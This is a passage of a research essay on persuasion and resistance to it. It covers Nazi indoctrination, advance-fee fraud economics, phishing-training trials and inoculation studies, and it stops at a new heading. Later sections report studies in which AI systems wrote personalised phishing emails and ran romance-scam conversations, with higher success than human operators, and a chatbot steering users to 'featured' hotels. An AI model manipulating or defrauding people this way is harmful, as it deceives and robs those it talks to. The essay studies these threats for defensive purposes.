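Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, studied how long the effects lasted, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions asking whether Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. About 4 percent of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the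 1930s, more than twice the share among people born in the decade before or after.

The oldest members of this group were only 15 when the regime fell. They then spent half a century hearing that what the Nazis had taught them was false, but the difference remained. Open discussion may protect people from new lies without removing beliefs they absorbed as children.

People born in the 1920s had also grown up under the Nazis, and their average views of Jews were similarly negative. But committed antisemites were not unusually common among the men. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for units with very high casualties and died before they could be surveyed. They support this by showing that fewer men born in that decade survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

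Local history made a large difference to how well Nazi teaching worked. Voigtländer and Voth compared the survey answers with antisemitic parties' local vote shares between 1890 and 1912. Where those parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites, after allowing for education and other characteristics. For each additional 10 percentage points of vote share, the gap was about 4 points wider. Nazi teaching therefore worked best where it confirmed existing prejudice, but it had some effect even where there was little sign of it.

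The local numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members did not predict the effect. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth probably mattered most. They couldn't test this directly because every German child went through both, which left no comparison group. These children also lived through war and defeat at an impressionable age, which could also have affected their views.

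Radio did influence adults. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse radio access. While the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts turned in his favor, and the effect had reversed by the last competitive election that March. Later antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there had been little. These results are compatible with the finding about radio and children, because this study measured what adults did in the 1930s, while the other measured what former schoolchildren believed 60 years later.

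Mercier thinks mass persuasion rarely works on people who don't already agree. In strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, he says even Nazi and Stalinist propaganda was "surprisingly ineffective at changing people's minds". The broadcasts that backfired support this view, as does German readers' rejection of the Allied atrocity stories. He also argues, according to Traditions of Conflict, that state propaganda can signal the state's power without convincing anyone, so people who repeat a slogan may simply be afraid.

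Fear of the regime can't explain the survey answers, because the regime had been gone for more than 50 years. If anything, respondents in the 1990s had reason to hide such views. Mercier could reply that even among Germans born in the 1930s, about nine in ten were not committed antisemites. But a six-year-old has few political beliefs to check new claims against. An adult in a town with no antisemitic tradition could compare a broadcast with decades of living among Jewish neighbors, while a child there had the teacher's word and whatever the parents dared to say at home. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who wrote that children like him never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few parents were.

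## Scams from the Spanish Prisoner letter to phishing

Someone who pays a swindler usually finds out fairly soon that the promised fortune isn't coming, whereas a lie about a distant war can go unexposed for years. One of the oldest frauds is still in use, even though such clear feedback should have ended it quickly. In the Spanish Prisoner letters of the nineteenth century, a stranger wrote on behalf of a rich man locked up in Spain, who needed money to get out and would share his hidden fortune with anyone who helped. This is an *advance-fee fraud*, in which the victim makes a small payment now for a large reward that never arrives.

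The email version works the same way. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* describes a form in which a supposed attorney wants to move a large sum out of Nigeria, needs a partner abroad and offers a share of the money. Anyone who agrees soon has to send payments in advance to complete the transfer. Nearly everyone with basic internet skills knows this trick, but many people have fallen for it.

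### Who is left to fool

Every young adult and first-time internet user has to learn about advance-fee fraud from scratch. Suppose newcomers replace 2 percent of a population each year. In the word-of-mouth model, if each protected person can protect one other person a year, about 2 percent of the population will always be unprotected, however well known the fraud becomes.

The fraud can survive on far fewer people than that. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, guesses that one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would fall for it. One in 10,000 is still 20,000 people in a population of 200 million.

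If experience protects people from scams, older adults should resist them better than their reputation suggests. *Vulnerability to financial scams* (2020) presents fraud-report figures that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published in 2019. People aged 60 and over were more likely than younger adults to report that a scammer had targeted them, but less likely to report losing money. When they did lose money, they often lost more. Experience may explain part of this pattern, but older people may also be more willing to report a failed attempt, and different scams reach different age groups.

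### Why an implausible letter can pay

The fraud survives by finding new victims, but that doesn't explain why the letters remain so hard to believe. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined emails on a website that collects scams and found that 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed in "Nigeria". Scammers already lie in these emails, so they could easily claim to be from a less suspicious place, such as Switzerland.

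Herley's explanation starts with the scammer's workload. Sending a million emails takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence. Some of the people who reply will eventually pay, and Herley calls them viable targets. The others become suspicious or lose their nerve, and the scammer's effort on them is wasted.

Suppose a scammer can write to a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. Each of those 100 is worth $2,000 after expenses, while each person who replies and then backs out wastes $20 of effort. The scammer can send either a plausible letter or an absurd one. These numbers are invented, but they show how Herley's argument works:

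| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 90 | 50 |
| Replies from people who will back out | 10,000 | 500 |
| Gain from those who pay | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Effort wasted on the others | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Overall result | $20,000 loss | $90,000 profit |

A plausible scam letter brings in more victims but loses money, because wary people also reply and waste the scammer's time. Scammers do better with an implausible letter, which wary people ignore.

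The general rule is the scammer's version of the one that tells a receiver when to act on a message. If a target will pay with probability *P*, a victim brings a net gain of *G*, and a failed attempt wastes *C*, then the scammer should pursue the target when

*PG* > (1 − *P*)*C*.

If a scammer gains *G* from each victim and loses *C* on each failed attempt, pursuing everyone is profitable only when viable targets make up more than *C*/(*G* + *C*) of the population. If *G* is 99 times *C*, more than 1 percent of people must be viable targets.

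Now suppose that warnings spread until only 10 people in the million would pay. If the implausible letter still attracts five of them, along with 500 people who will back out, the scammer gains $10,000 from the five and wastes $10,000 on the 500. To make a profit, the scammer needs a letter that puts off even more of the people who would back out, and that letter will probably lose some of the remaining victims too.

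Herley gives an example in which the gain from a victim is nine times the effort wasted on a failed attempt. The scammer can't identify viable targets (people who would pay) with certainty, but given one viable and one non-viable person, guesses correctly which is which 90 percent of the time. When one person in ten is viable, the scammer does best by pursuing about 82 percent of the viable targets, and 8.2 percent of the population become victims. When one in a hundred is viable, the scammer does best by pursuing only 34 percent of them, and 0.34 percent of the population become victims. A tenfold drop in the number of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold. Two thirds of the remaining viable targets escape because so many other people have become wary that the scammer has too much trouble finding the ones who would pay.

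As vigilance spreads, scammers find it harder to target the people who are still unprotected, because they can learn what such people look like only from earlier victims, who become scarce. This limits a danger that the simple model of spreading defenses leaves open. Past victims are an exception, because the scammer already knows who they are. Herley suggests that they may be more likely to fall for a related fraud that offers to recover their lost money, so being cheated once may not protect someone against a new tactic that exploits the loss.

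Some people who recognize the scam, called scam-baiters, reply anyway and keep the scammer talking. This protects strangers as well as themselves, which deleting the email would not do. In the invented example, 4,500 such replies would eliminate the entire $90,000 profit from the implausible letter.

Herley's paper contains no data on what scammers earn, so it shows that an implausible letter could be profitable but not that scammers choose it for that reason. They may copy letters from each other. If they copied the ones that made the most money, they would also end up using implausible letters, without needing to understand why those letters worked.

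flyingpenguin's blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, which has the same title as Herley's paper, calls his argument a tautology. That charge doesn't affect the arithmetic, which requires only that some people who reply will pay and others won't. The post also objects that victims often persist despite warnings from friends, family and banks, because they are confident they can handle the situation. This objection is more serious, because if many victims have already heard that the offer is a fraud and don't think the warning applies to them, warning more people won't make viable targets much rarer.

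The protection that vigilant people give others also depends on scammers having to spend effort on replies. If software cut the wasted effort in the example from $20 to 20 cents per reply, the plausible letter would make $178,000 and the implausible one $99,900. The plausible letter becomes more profitable once the wasted effort falls below about $8.40 per reply. Cheap automated conversation should therefore make scams more believable, and people who have learned to dismiss absurd letters will be less prepared for them.

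Such automation is already possible. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an emotional relationship before asking for money, and criminal groups have relied on trafficked or coerced workers to hold the conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared human operators with an AI agent in seven-day conversations. Participants carried out the AI's request 46 percent of the time and the human operators' 18 percent of the time. If AI costs less per conversation and succeeds more often, both *C* and *G* change in the scammer's favor.

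### Does having heard of a scam protect people?

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees American stockbrokers, paid for the research. Forty-seven percent of respondents hadn't engaged with the scammer, 30 percent had engaged but lost nothing, and 23 percent had lost money.

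Nine percent of people who already knew about the scam lost money, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't heard of it. General knowledge of scammers' methods may help as well. Among people who never engaged, 49 percent said it had helped them, compared with 25 percent of those who engaged but kept their money. The survey didn't ask victims the same question, which weakens the evidence that knowledge of known scams helps people resist new ones.

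The difference between 9 and 34 percent probably overstates how much knowledge protects people, because famous scams may also be easier to resist. Of people who reported a fake tax collector, 3 percent had lost money, compared with 47 percent of those who reported an online purchase scam. A threatening call from a stranger is suspicious even to someone who has never heard of the scam, but a fake shop looks like a real one. If more people had heard of the tax scam than of the purchase scam, people who already knew about a scam would seem better protected partly because the one they met was easier to resist.

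Someone who hung up on a scammer may also misremember having known about the trick all along, and a victim may not want to admit to having ignored a warning. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people, and fewer than 2 percent completed the survey. The results also leave out people who never realized they had been cheated, because they could not have reported the scam.

News stories were the most common source of information about scams in the survey. More than 40 percent of respondents had learned about scams by word of mouth, and only 15 percent mentioned public service announcements. People who lost money felt lonelier on average, and people who had nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money. Lonely people may find an attentive stranger more appealing, and they may also lack a friend who would tell them that the offer is a scam.

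Other people can even supply the knowledge at the last minute. A fifth of those who engaged said that an organization had tried to intervene, often through a bank teller or a clerk at a money transfer service, and 51 percent of that group avoided losing money. But shame can give victims a good reason not to warn others. Among people who hadn't engaged, 43 percent thought victims were gullible, and even 36 percent of victims agreed.

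### Phishing tests at work

*Phishing* messages imitate a trusted person or organization to get passwords, money or access to a computer. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and direct anyone who clicks to a page explaining the mistake. The employer records what people do, so the results don't depend on memory. The exercises also provide the quick, clear feedback that people seem to need to learn.

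Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months ending in October 2020. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Employees clicked on 5.7 percent of the emails. About 32 percent of employees clicked at least once, and a quarter did something dangerous, such as entering their password.

The company had randomly chosen half of the employees to see a training page after they fell for an email. Over the whole study, these employees clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The researchers suggest the page may have given people a false sense that the company's technical staff were protecting them.

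A later trial found a small benefit of training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing that a California hospital system sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. After clicking, one group saw only an error page. The other four saw training that was either general or specific to the email, presented as either a page to read or a set of interactive questions. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

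The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. The vacation email is hard to resist because it resembles a message employees have good reason to read. Neither study measured how many honest emails employees ignored, so a lower click rate could result from distrusting all emails as easily as from telling fake ones from honest ones.

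By the end of the hospital study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. Employees clicked on about 13 percent of all the emails, so if everyone had been equally likely to click, about two thirds would have done so at least once. The actual share was only somewhat lower, which means that some people fell for phishing more easily than others, but most could be fooled by the right email at the right moment. Herley's division between viable and non-viable people fits a fraud that takes weeks of correspondence better than one that takes a single click.

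The training may have had so little effect partly because few employees read it. More than half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. In earlier laboratory studies with more positive results, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fall for later emails than those who started one without finishing it. This may be because more careful people were more likely to finish, although employees who finished the non-interactive pages showed no such benefit.

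Even people who learn from security training may soon forget what they learned. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefit of training disappeared within one to five months. In their own data, employees who had recently completed their mandatory annual course clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it long before.

Attention seems to matter more than instruction. Lain and colleagues put a short warning at the top of the emails for a third of the employees, a detailed warning for another third, and no warning for the rest. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times, those with the short warning 1,427 times, and those with the detailed warning 1,289 times. The detailed warning explained what was suspicious, but it was not significantly more effective than the short one. Most employees presumably knew what phishing was, and the warnings reminded them to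 think about it. In a later experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, Lain's team found that training worked no better than an email that warned of consequences for failing future tests.

These trials mostly measure what a brief lesson adds for adults who have already heard of phishing, so they don't show that people can't learn to resist it. Experience also seems to matter, since employees aged 18 and 19 in Lain's study clicked much more than any other age group. But employees in their fifties clicked more than those in their twenties, so resistance doesn't simply grow with age.

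An organization can also benefit from its most alert members. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and 4,260 participants used it at least once. Reports came in fast enough to reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes. A company can therefore respond quickly even if most employees never learn to recognize the email, as long as someone acts on the first reports and warns the others.

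### When AI writes the message

AI can write a different email for each recipient, which used to take too much work for a mass fraud. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized phishing on 101 people. Twelve percent clicked on an ordinary phishing email, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had helped with.

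These figures are imprecise because, with about 25 people in each group, one click changes the rate by four percentage points. The researchers recruited participants mainly at universities, and the participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", according to an earlier version of the paper, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. People who are expecting emails from a study probably click more than usual. The AI matched the human experts, but it could cheaply gather information about each person and write to them individually, while the experts wrote one message for their whole group.

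In a much larger trial, human writers had the same information as the AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. Recipients clicked on 4.1 percent of the generic emails written by humans and 3.7 percent of those written by AI. The click rate for personalized AI emails was about 10 percent. It was 24 percent for personalized emails that a security researcher spent seven minutes each writing, though only 99 people received them.

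The researchers conclude that AI personalization nearly tripled the click rate. But the AI could personalize an email only if it found something about the recipient online, and people with an online presence seem to click more in general. Of roughly 300 people with an online presence who received the generic AI email instead, about 7 percent clicked. Personalization may therefore have added only about three percentage points, rather than the six in the headline figures.

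More personal information didn't make the AI's emails more effective either. About 12 percent of people with little or moderate information online clicked, compared with 6 percent of those with the most. One possible reason is that the AI tended to lose details when it had more material to condense. Prominent academics may also have learned from receiving many dubious conference invitations to ignore flattering emails from strangers.

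AI-written phishing can still be a serious problem even though the human expert got more clicks. The expert would need almost 12 hours to reach a hundred people and would get 24 clicks. The AI could send personalized emails to the same number for about $3 and get 10 clicks, and it could then go on to thousands more. The AI emails came from models small enough for an attacker to run privately, and stronger models may well close the gap in quality.

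AI also removes some signs people have learned to look for. Respondents in DeLiema and colleagues' survey recommended checking for misspelled words, which a language model rarely produces. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from a public collection. The more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. Someone who has learned to expect bad English and impersonal messages from fraudsters may thus be easier to fool with a fluent, personal message than someone who hasn't.

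Other habits work better against new scams. Calling the bank on a number from its own website works whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and however good the spelling is. The university employees had received a briefing and training materials before the emails arrived, but many still clicked. BIFOLD, the institute where some of the researchers work, recommends including personalized attacks in training, so people learn that a message can contain a lot of information about them and still be false.

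### Why losses don't measure susceptibility

Official fraud figures may not show whether people are getting better at resisting scams. According to DeLiema and colleagues, the FTC received more than 372,000 fraud complaints in 2018 from people who had lost money, over $1.5 billion in total, and another 1.1 million from people who reported no loss. Complaints involving a loss had risen by about 34 percent in a year. Heiding and colleagues' earlier paper reports that annual phishing reports to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023.

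These increases don't show that people became more gullible, because

total losses = number of attempts × share that succeed × average loss.

If attempts triple while the share that succeed falls by half, there will be 50 percent more victims even though people have become twice as good at resisting. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, and each attack can reach many people.

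More attempts also catch more people, even when nobody's judgment has changed. The employees in Lain and colleagues' study clicked on fewer than 6 percent of the emails, but after eight emails nearly a third had clicked on at least one. An employer who counted only victims might think its staff were getting steadily worse at spotting scams.

A few additional wealthy victims could noticeably raise the average loss even if most people had become more careful. In 2018 the average was about $4,000 per complaint in the FTC's figures, while the median loss people reported to the Better Business Bureau was $152. The two systems cover different cases, but a gap this large suggests that a small number of very large losses make up much of the total.

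About 25 percent of complaints in the FTC's 2018 figures involved a loss, but this share is a poor measure of how often scams succeed. Most people delete a scam email without reporting it, so the true share of attempts that succeed must be far lower. The share in the complaints would also rise if people got bored of reporting failed attempts, even if scams were no more successful.

Measuring learning requires sending similar messages to similar people in different years. The German university came close to this by accident. In two phishing exercises in 2024, 5.3 percent of its academic staff and 7.0 percent of its other staff clicked on fake password messages. Czybik and colleagues' later trial included a generic human-written email that followed the same pattern, and 4.1 percent clicked. The employees may have learned from the earlier exercises, but the researchers point out that more of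 them may have been on vacation and some email accounts may no longer have been in use.

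## Teaching resistance on purpose

People usually learn about a scam from a news story, a friend or their own loss. Schools, governments and companies can instead teach a defense before most people encounter the tactic, which should shorten the response lag. In the word-of-mouth model, if each protected person passes the defense on once a year, it takes 4.6 years to spread from 1 percent of the population to half. A campaign that taught 20 percent of people at the start would cut this to 1.4 years, provided they remembered the lesson.

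Earlier attempts to teach people to resist manipulation were discouraging. Phishing training at work barely lowered click rates, and critics of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis feared that its pupils were learning to distrust everything. Psychologists have since tested this kind of teaching on tens of thousands of people.

### A warning and a weakened dose

The psychologist William McGuire proposed *inoculation theory* in 1961. A vaccine contains a weakened virus that prompts the body to make antibodies, and McGuire thought that weak counterarguments could likewise prepare people for strong ones. Fears that captors had brainwashed American prisoners in the Korean War prompted his research. He first tested the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, which people have had little practice defending.

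*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) divides an inoculation into two parts. The first is a warning that someone may try to mislead you. The second is a weakened example of the misleading message, with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Researchers call this *prebunking* because it comes before the false message, whereas debunking comes after.

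A lesson can refute one claim, such as a petition's suggestion that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming, or it can explain a tactic, such as stirring up anger in place of giving evidence, and leave people to spot it in new messages. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found larger effects for lessons about particular claims, perhaps because people find them easier to remember and apply. But senders can always make new claims, and the hope is that lessons about tactics, though less effective at first, will carry over to those claims better.

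There is some evidence that resistance carries over to material a lesson didn't cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found "umbrella protection", meaning resistance to arguments the lesson had not mentioned. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that a 15-minute game about tactics helped people resist false stories that had gone viral. Those stories used tactics the game had taught, though, which are easier to recognize in a new story than tactics nobody has explained.

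### A game and five videos

The game was Bad News, in which players build a following by spreading fake news and lose if their credibility runs out. They learn six tactics: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, inventing conspiracies, discrediting opponents and trolling.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes the first large test of the game Bad News, published in 2019. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of three false and two true headlines before and after playing. Ratings of the false headlines fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones changed by at most 0.04. That test had no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports a test of 196 people that included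 a control group, which played Tetris. The Bad News players got better at spotting the manipulation tactics in 18 fake headlines.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five 90-second cartoons. Each explained one tactic: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The examples were harmless and funny, and one came from the television series Family Guy. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then judged ten social media posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or a neutral version.

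The videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had less effect on which posts people judged trustworthy (0.10 to 0.44) or said they would share (0.10 to 0.34).

Two of the videos also ran as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of viewing, the researchers asked some viewers which tactic a headline used, and compared their answers with those of similar users who had not seen the video. They collected 22,632 answers in total. Viewers identified the tactic correctly about 5 percent more often, slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

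Every headline in the YouTube test contained one of the two tactics, so a viewer who had just learned about false dichotomies and saw them everywhere would have scored well. One of the "emotional language" headlines was a heartwarming story about an airline. The test also told people to look for a tactic, which people rarely do while scrolling through a feed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that people who recognize a tactic when asked may not notice it otherwise. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, mentions one study in which inoculation reduced likes and shares of misinformation on a simulated site, but no field study that measured liking or sharing.

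### How quickly the lessons fade

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to find out how long inoculation lasts. Participants read a text about the climate petition, played Bad News, or watched the video about emotional language. Different groups took the test immediately, after eight or nine days, or after 29 days. Some people in the 29-day group also got a booster lesson after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

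| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in eight days and by more than 60 percent in a month. The game's effect faded faster. Maertens and colleagues are inconsistent about the video. Their final experiment still found an effect after 29 days, but they also write that video effects lost significance within two weeks.

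The best booster was a video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, which raised the effect to 0.44, higher than it had been right after the first viewing. A video that only reminded people of the danger left the effect at 0.26, hardly better than no booster. Repeating the text also seemed to help, but the difference between one reading and two could have been due to chance.

McGuire's theory holds that a sense of threat motivates people to defend themselves. In these experiments, how much of the lesson people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. Similarly, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports that a five-day game improved people's recognition of misinformation by increasing their persuasion knowledge, not by making them feel threatened. That improvement had also disappeared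 by the follow-up.

Forgetting this fast would change the results of the word-of-mouth model, which assumed a forgetting rate of 0.2 a year in the earlier example. If the text's effect is a rough guide to the share of people it protects, its decline over 29 days corresponds to a rate of about 12 a year. Each protected person would then have to teach someone else every month to keep protection from shrinking. The long-run rate is probably lower, since people forget most in the first days. People who learned to ignore banner ads had an advantage over these participants, because they got more practice on every web page they visited.

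### Better judgment or more distrust?

If people rate false headlines as less reliable after a lesson, they may have learned to tell false from true, or they may trust all headlines less. Signal detection theory can separate the two. Suppose a reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Accepting a true headline is a *hit*, and accepting a false one is a *false alarm*. Before the lesson, the reader accepts 80 of the true headlines and 40 of the false ones.

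| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| After learning discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| After learning blanket distrust | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |

The last column measures discrimination as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both lessons halve the false alarms, so an experiment with only false headlines could not tell them apart. But the reader who learned blanket distrust is no better at judging headlines than before, and now demands more evidence before believing any of them.

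The kind of resistance people learn matters more when most news is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, an untrained reader misjudges 21 of the 100. Learning to tell true headlines from false ones reduces that to 20, while becoming more distrustful of all headlines raises it to 39.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They estimated how often a player would rate a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure rose from 73 to 75 percent among the Bad News players in Basol and colleagues' experiment, which could be chance, but these players became clearly more inclined to call any headline false. In the 2019 test the figure rose from 88 to 91 percent, but the true headlines there had been major news stories that players already trusted.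 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games mainly taught players to distrust headlines in general.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion with new data. Four teams of psychology students repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment with more true tweets. All four teams found that playing the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

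Inoculation researchers have replied in two ways. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, accepted that the games might affect how people judge real news and added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. In an experiment with 2,558 people, the game with exercises improved people's ability to tell real news from misinformation by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the game alone did not improve it.

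Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) disputed the criticism in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from unreliable information without making them more skeptical in general. Two of them had helped make the YouTube videos, but their analysis is much larger than the critics' and also uses signal detection theory.

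In *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), the critics Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham followed up an Indian experiment in which Bad News had improved discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that experiment had seen the same set of headlines before the game and a second set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave half of their 150 Indian participants the sets in reverse order, and both the improvement and any increase in distrust disappeared. But their experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2, which is about what the more favorable studies of the game suggest.

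Experiments can also create distrust. The consensus statement suggests that participants may become more skeptical when a test contains more false items than true ones, and Seabrooke and colleagues' tests had six false headlines and two true ones. This can't easily explain Graham and colleagues' result, because they deliberately added true tweets. The evidence is stronger for the videos than for the game, since viewers could tell manipulative posts from closely matched neutral ones. If Bad News improves discrimination at all, the improvement is probably small.

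Other common ways of fighting misinformation have similar problems. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news about misinformation. In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale. A fact-check that emphasized who had made the claim also lowered belief in unrelated true statements, by 0.11 points. Most of the other posts, in both the United States and Poland, increased doubt about true statements without making people better at telling true from false. In Hong Kong the researchers found no significant effects. When they surveyed the Americans again a week later, the good and bad effects had both disappeared.

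A lesson might avoid causing blanket distrust by addressing it directly. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims and reminded them that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. The 749 American participants then rated true claims and false ones written by AI on a seven-point scale.

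The full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. For claims on unfamiliar topics, the gap widened by 0.42 points, which was statistically significant. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The lesson seems to help most on unfamiliar topics, but participants reported how familiar they were with a topic only after the lesson, which may have influenced their answers.

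### Training against AI persuaders

People who talk to an AI system can learn how it works, even though they can't learn every argument it might use. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes that people experience AI's failures for themselves instead of just hearing about them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a lesson in which people play the part of a language model being trained.

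The lesson takes about 15 minutes and follows the main stages of training a language model. Participants predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers to questions, and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. Along the way, they produce a persuasive message about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

Of the 274 American adults in the study, 141 took this lesson and 133 watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels, some of them marked "featured".

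The trained group had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, *p* = .045). If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37 percent of trained people would be. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

The money was imaginary, and because participants met the chatbot in the same session as the lesson, the study can't show whether the protection lasts. It is also unclear why the lesson worked. Participants who took it rated their knowledge of AI more highly, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Practice at writing persuasive messages may have mattered more than learning about AI training, or the interactive lesson may have left people more alert than the video did.

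Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, which looks like blanket distrust. But the amounts people paid give some sign that training helped them tell the appeals apart. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Only about 11 people in the control group paid that chatbot, though, so a few large payments could explain that difference. Trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did, even though it was steering them toward featured hotels.

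### Reach and repetition

Organized teaching can spread much faster than word of mouth. The YouTube campaign showed its videos to about 5.4 million people in 15 days, and 967,000 of them watched for at least 30 seconds. Each view cost about five cents. Maertens and colleagues report that similar videos had more than 42 million views in Germany. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, over a million people have played Bad News. Translators have adapted it into more than 20 languages.

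Most of these people probably had the lesson only once. The experiments suggest repeating a text or video about once a month, and a game perhaps every week. At the YouTube price, showing 100 million people a video every month would cost about $60 million a year. Maertens and colleagues expect people to forget more slowly after several boosters, so fewer reminders may be enough later on, but they gave their own participants only one booster.

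## Repeated conversations with persuasive AI

A person who uses a chatbot every day gets far more practice with it than a 15-minute lesson provides, and might learn when to doubt it much as people learned to skip banner ads. But to learn that a chatbot is misleading them, people have to find out that it was wrong, whereas they can skip a banner without knowing whether the ad is honest.

### Ten questions with a persuader

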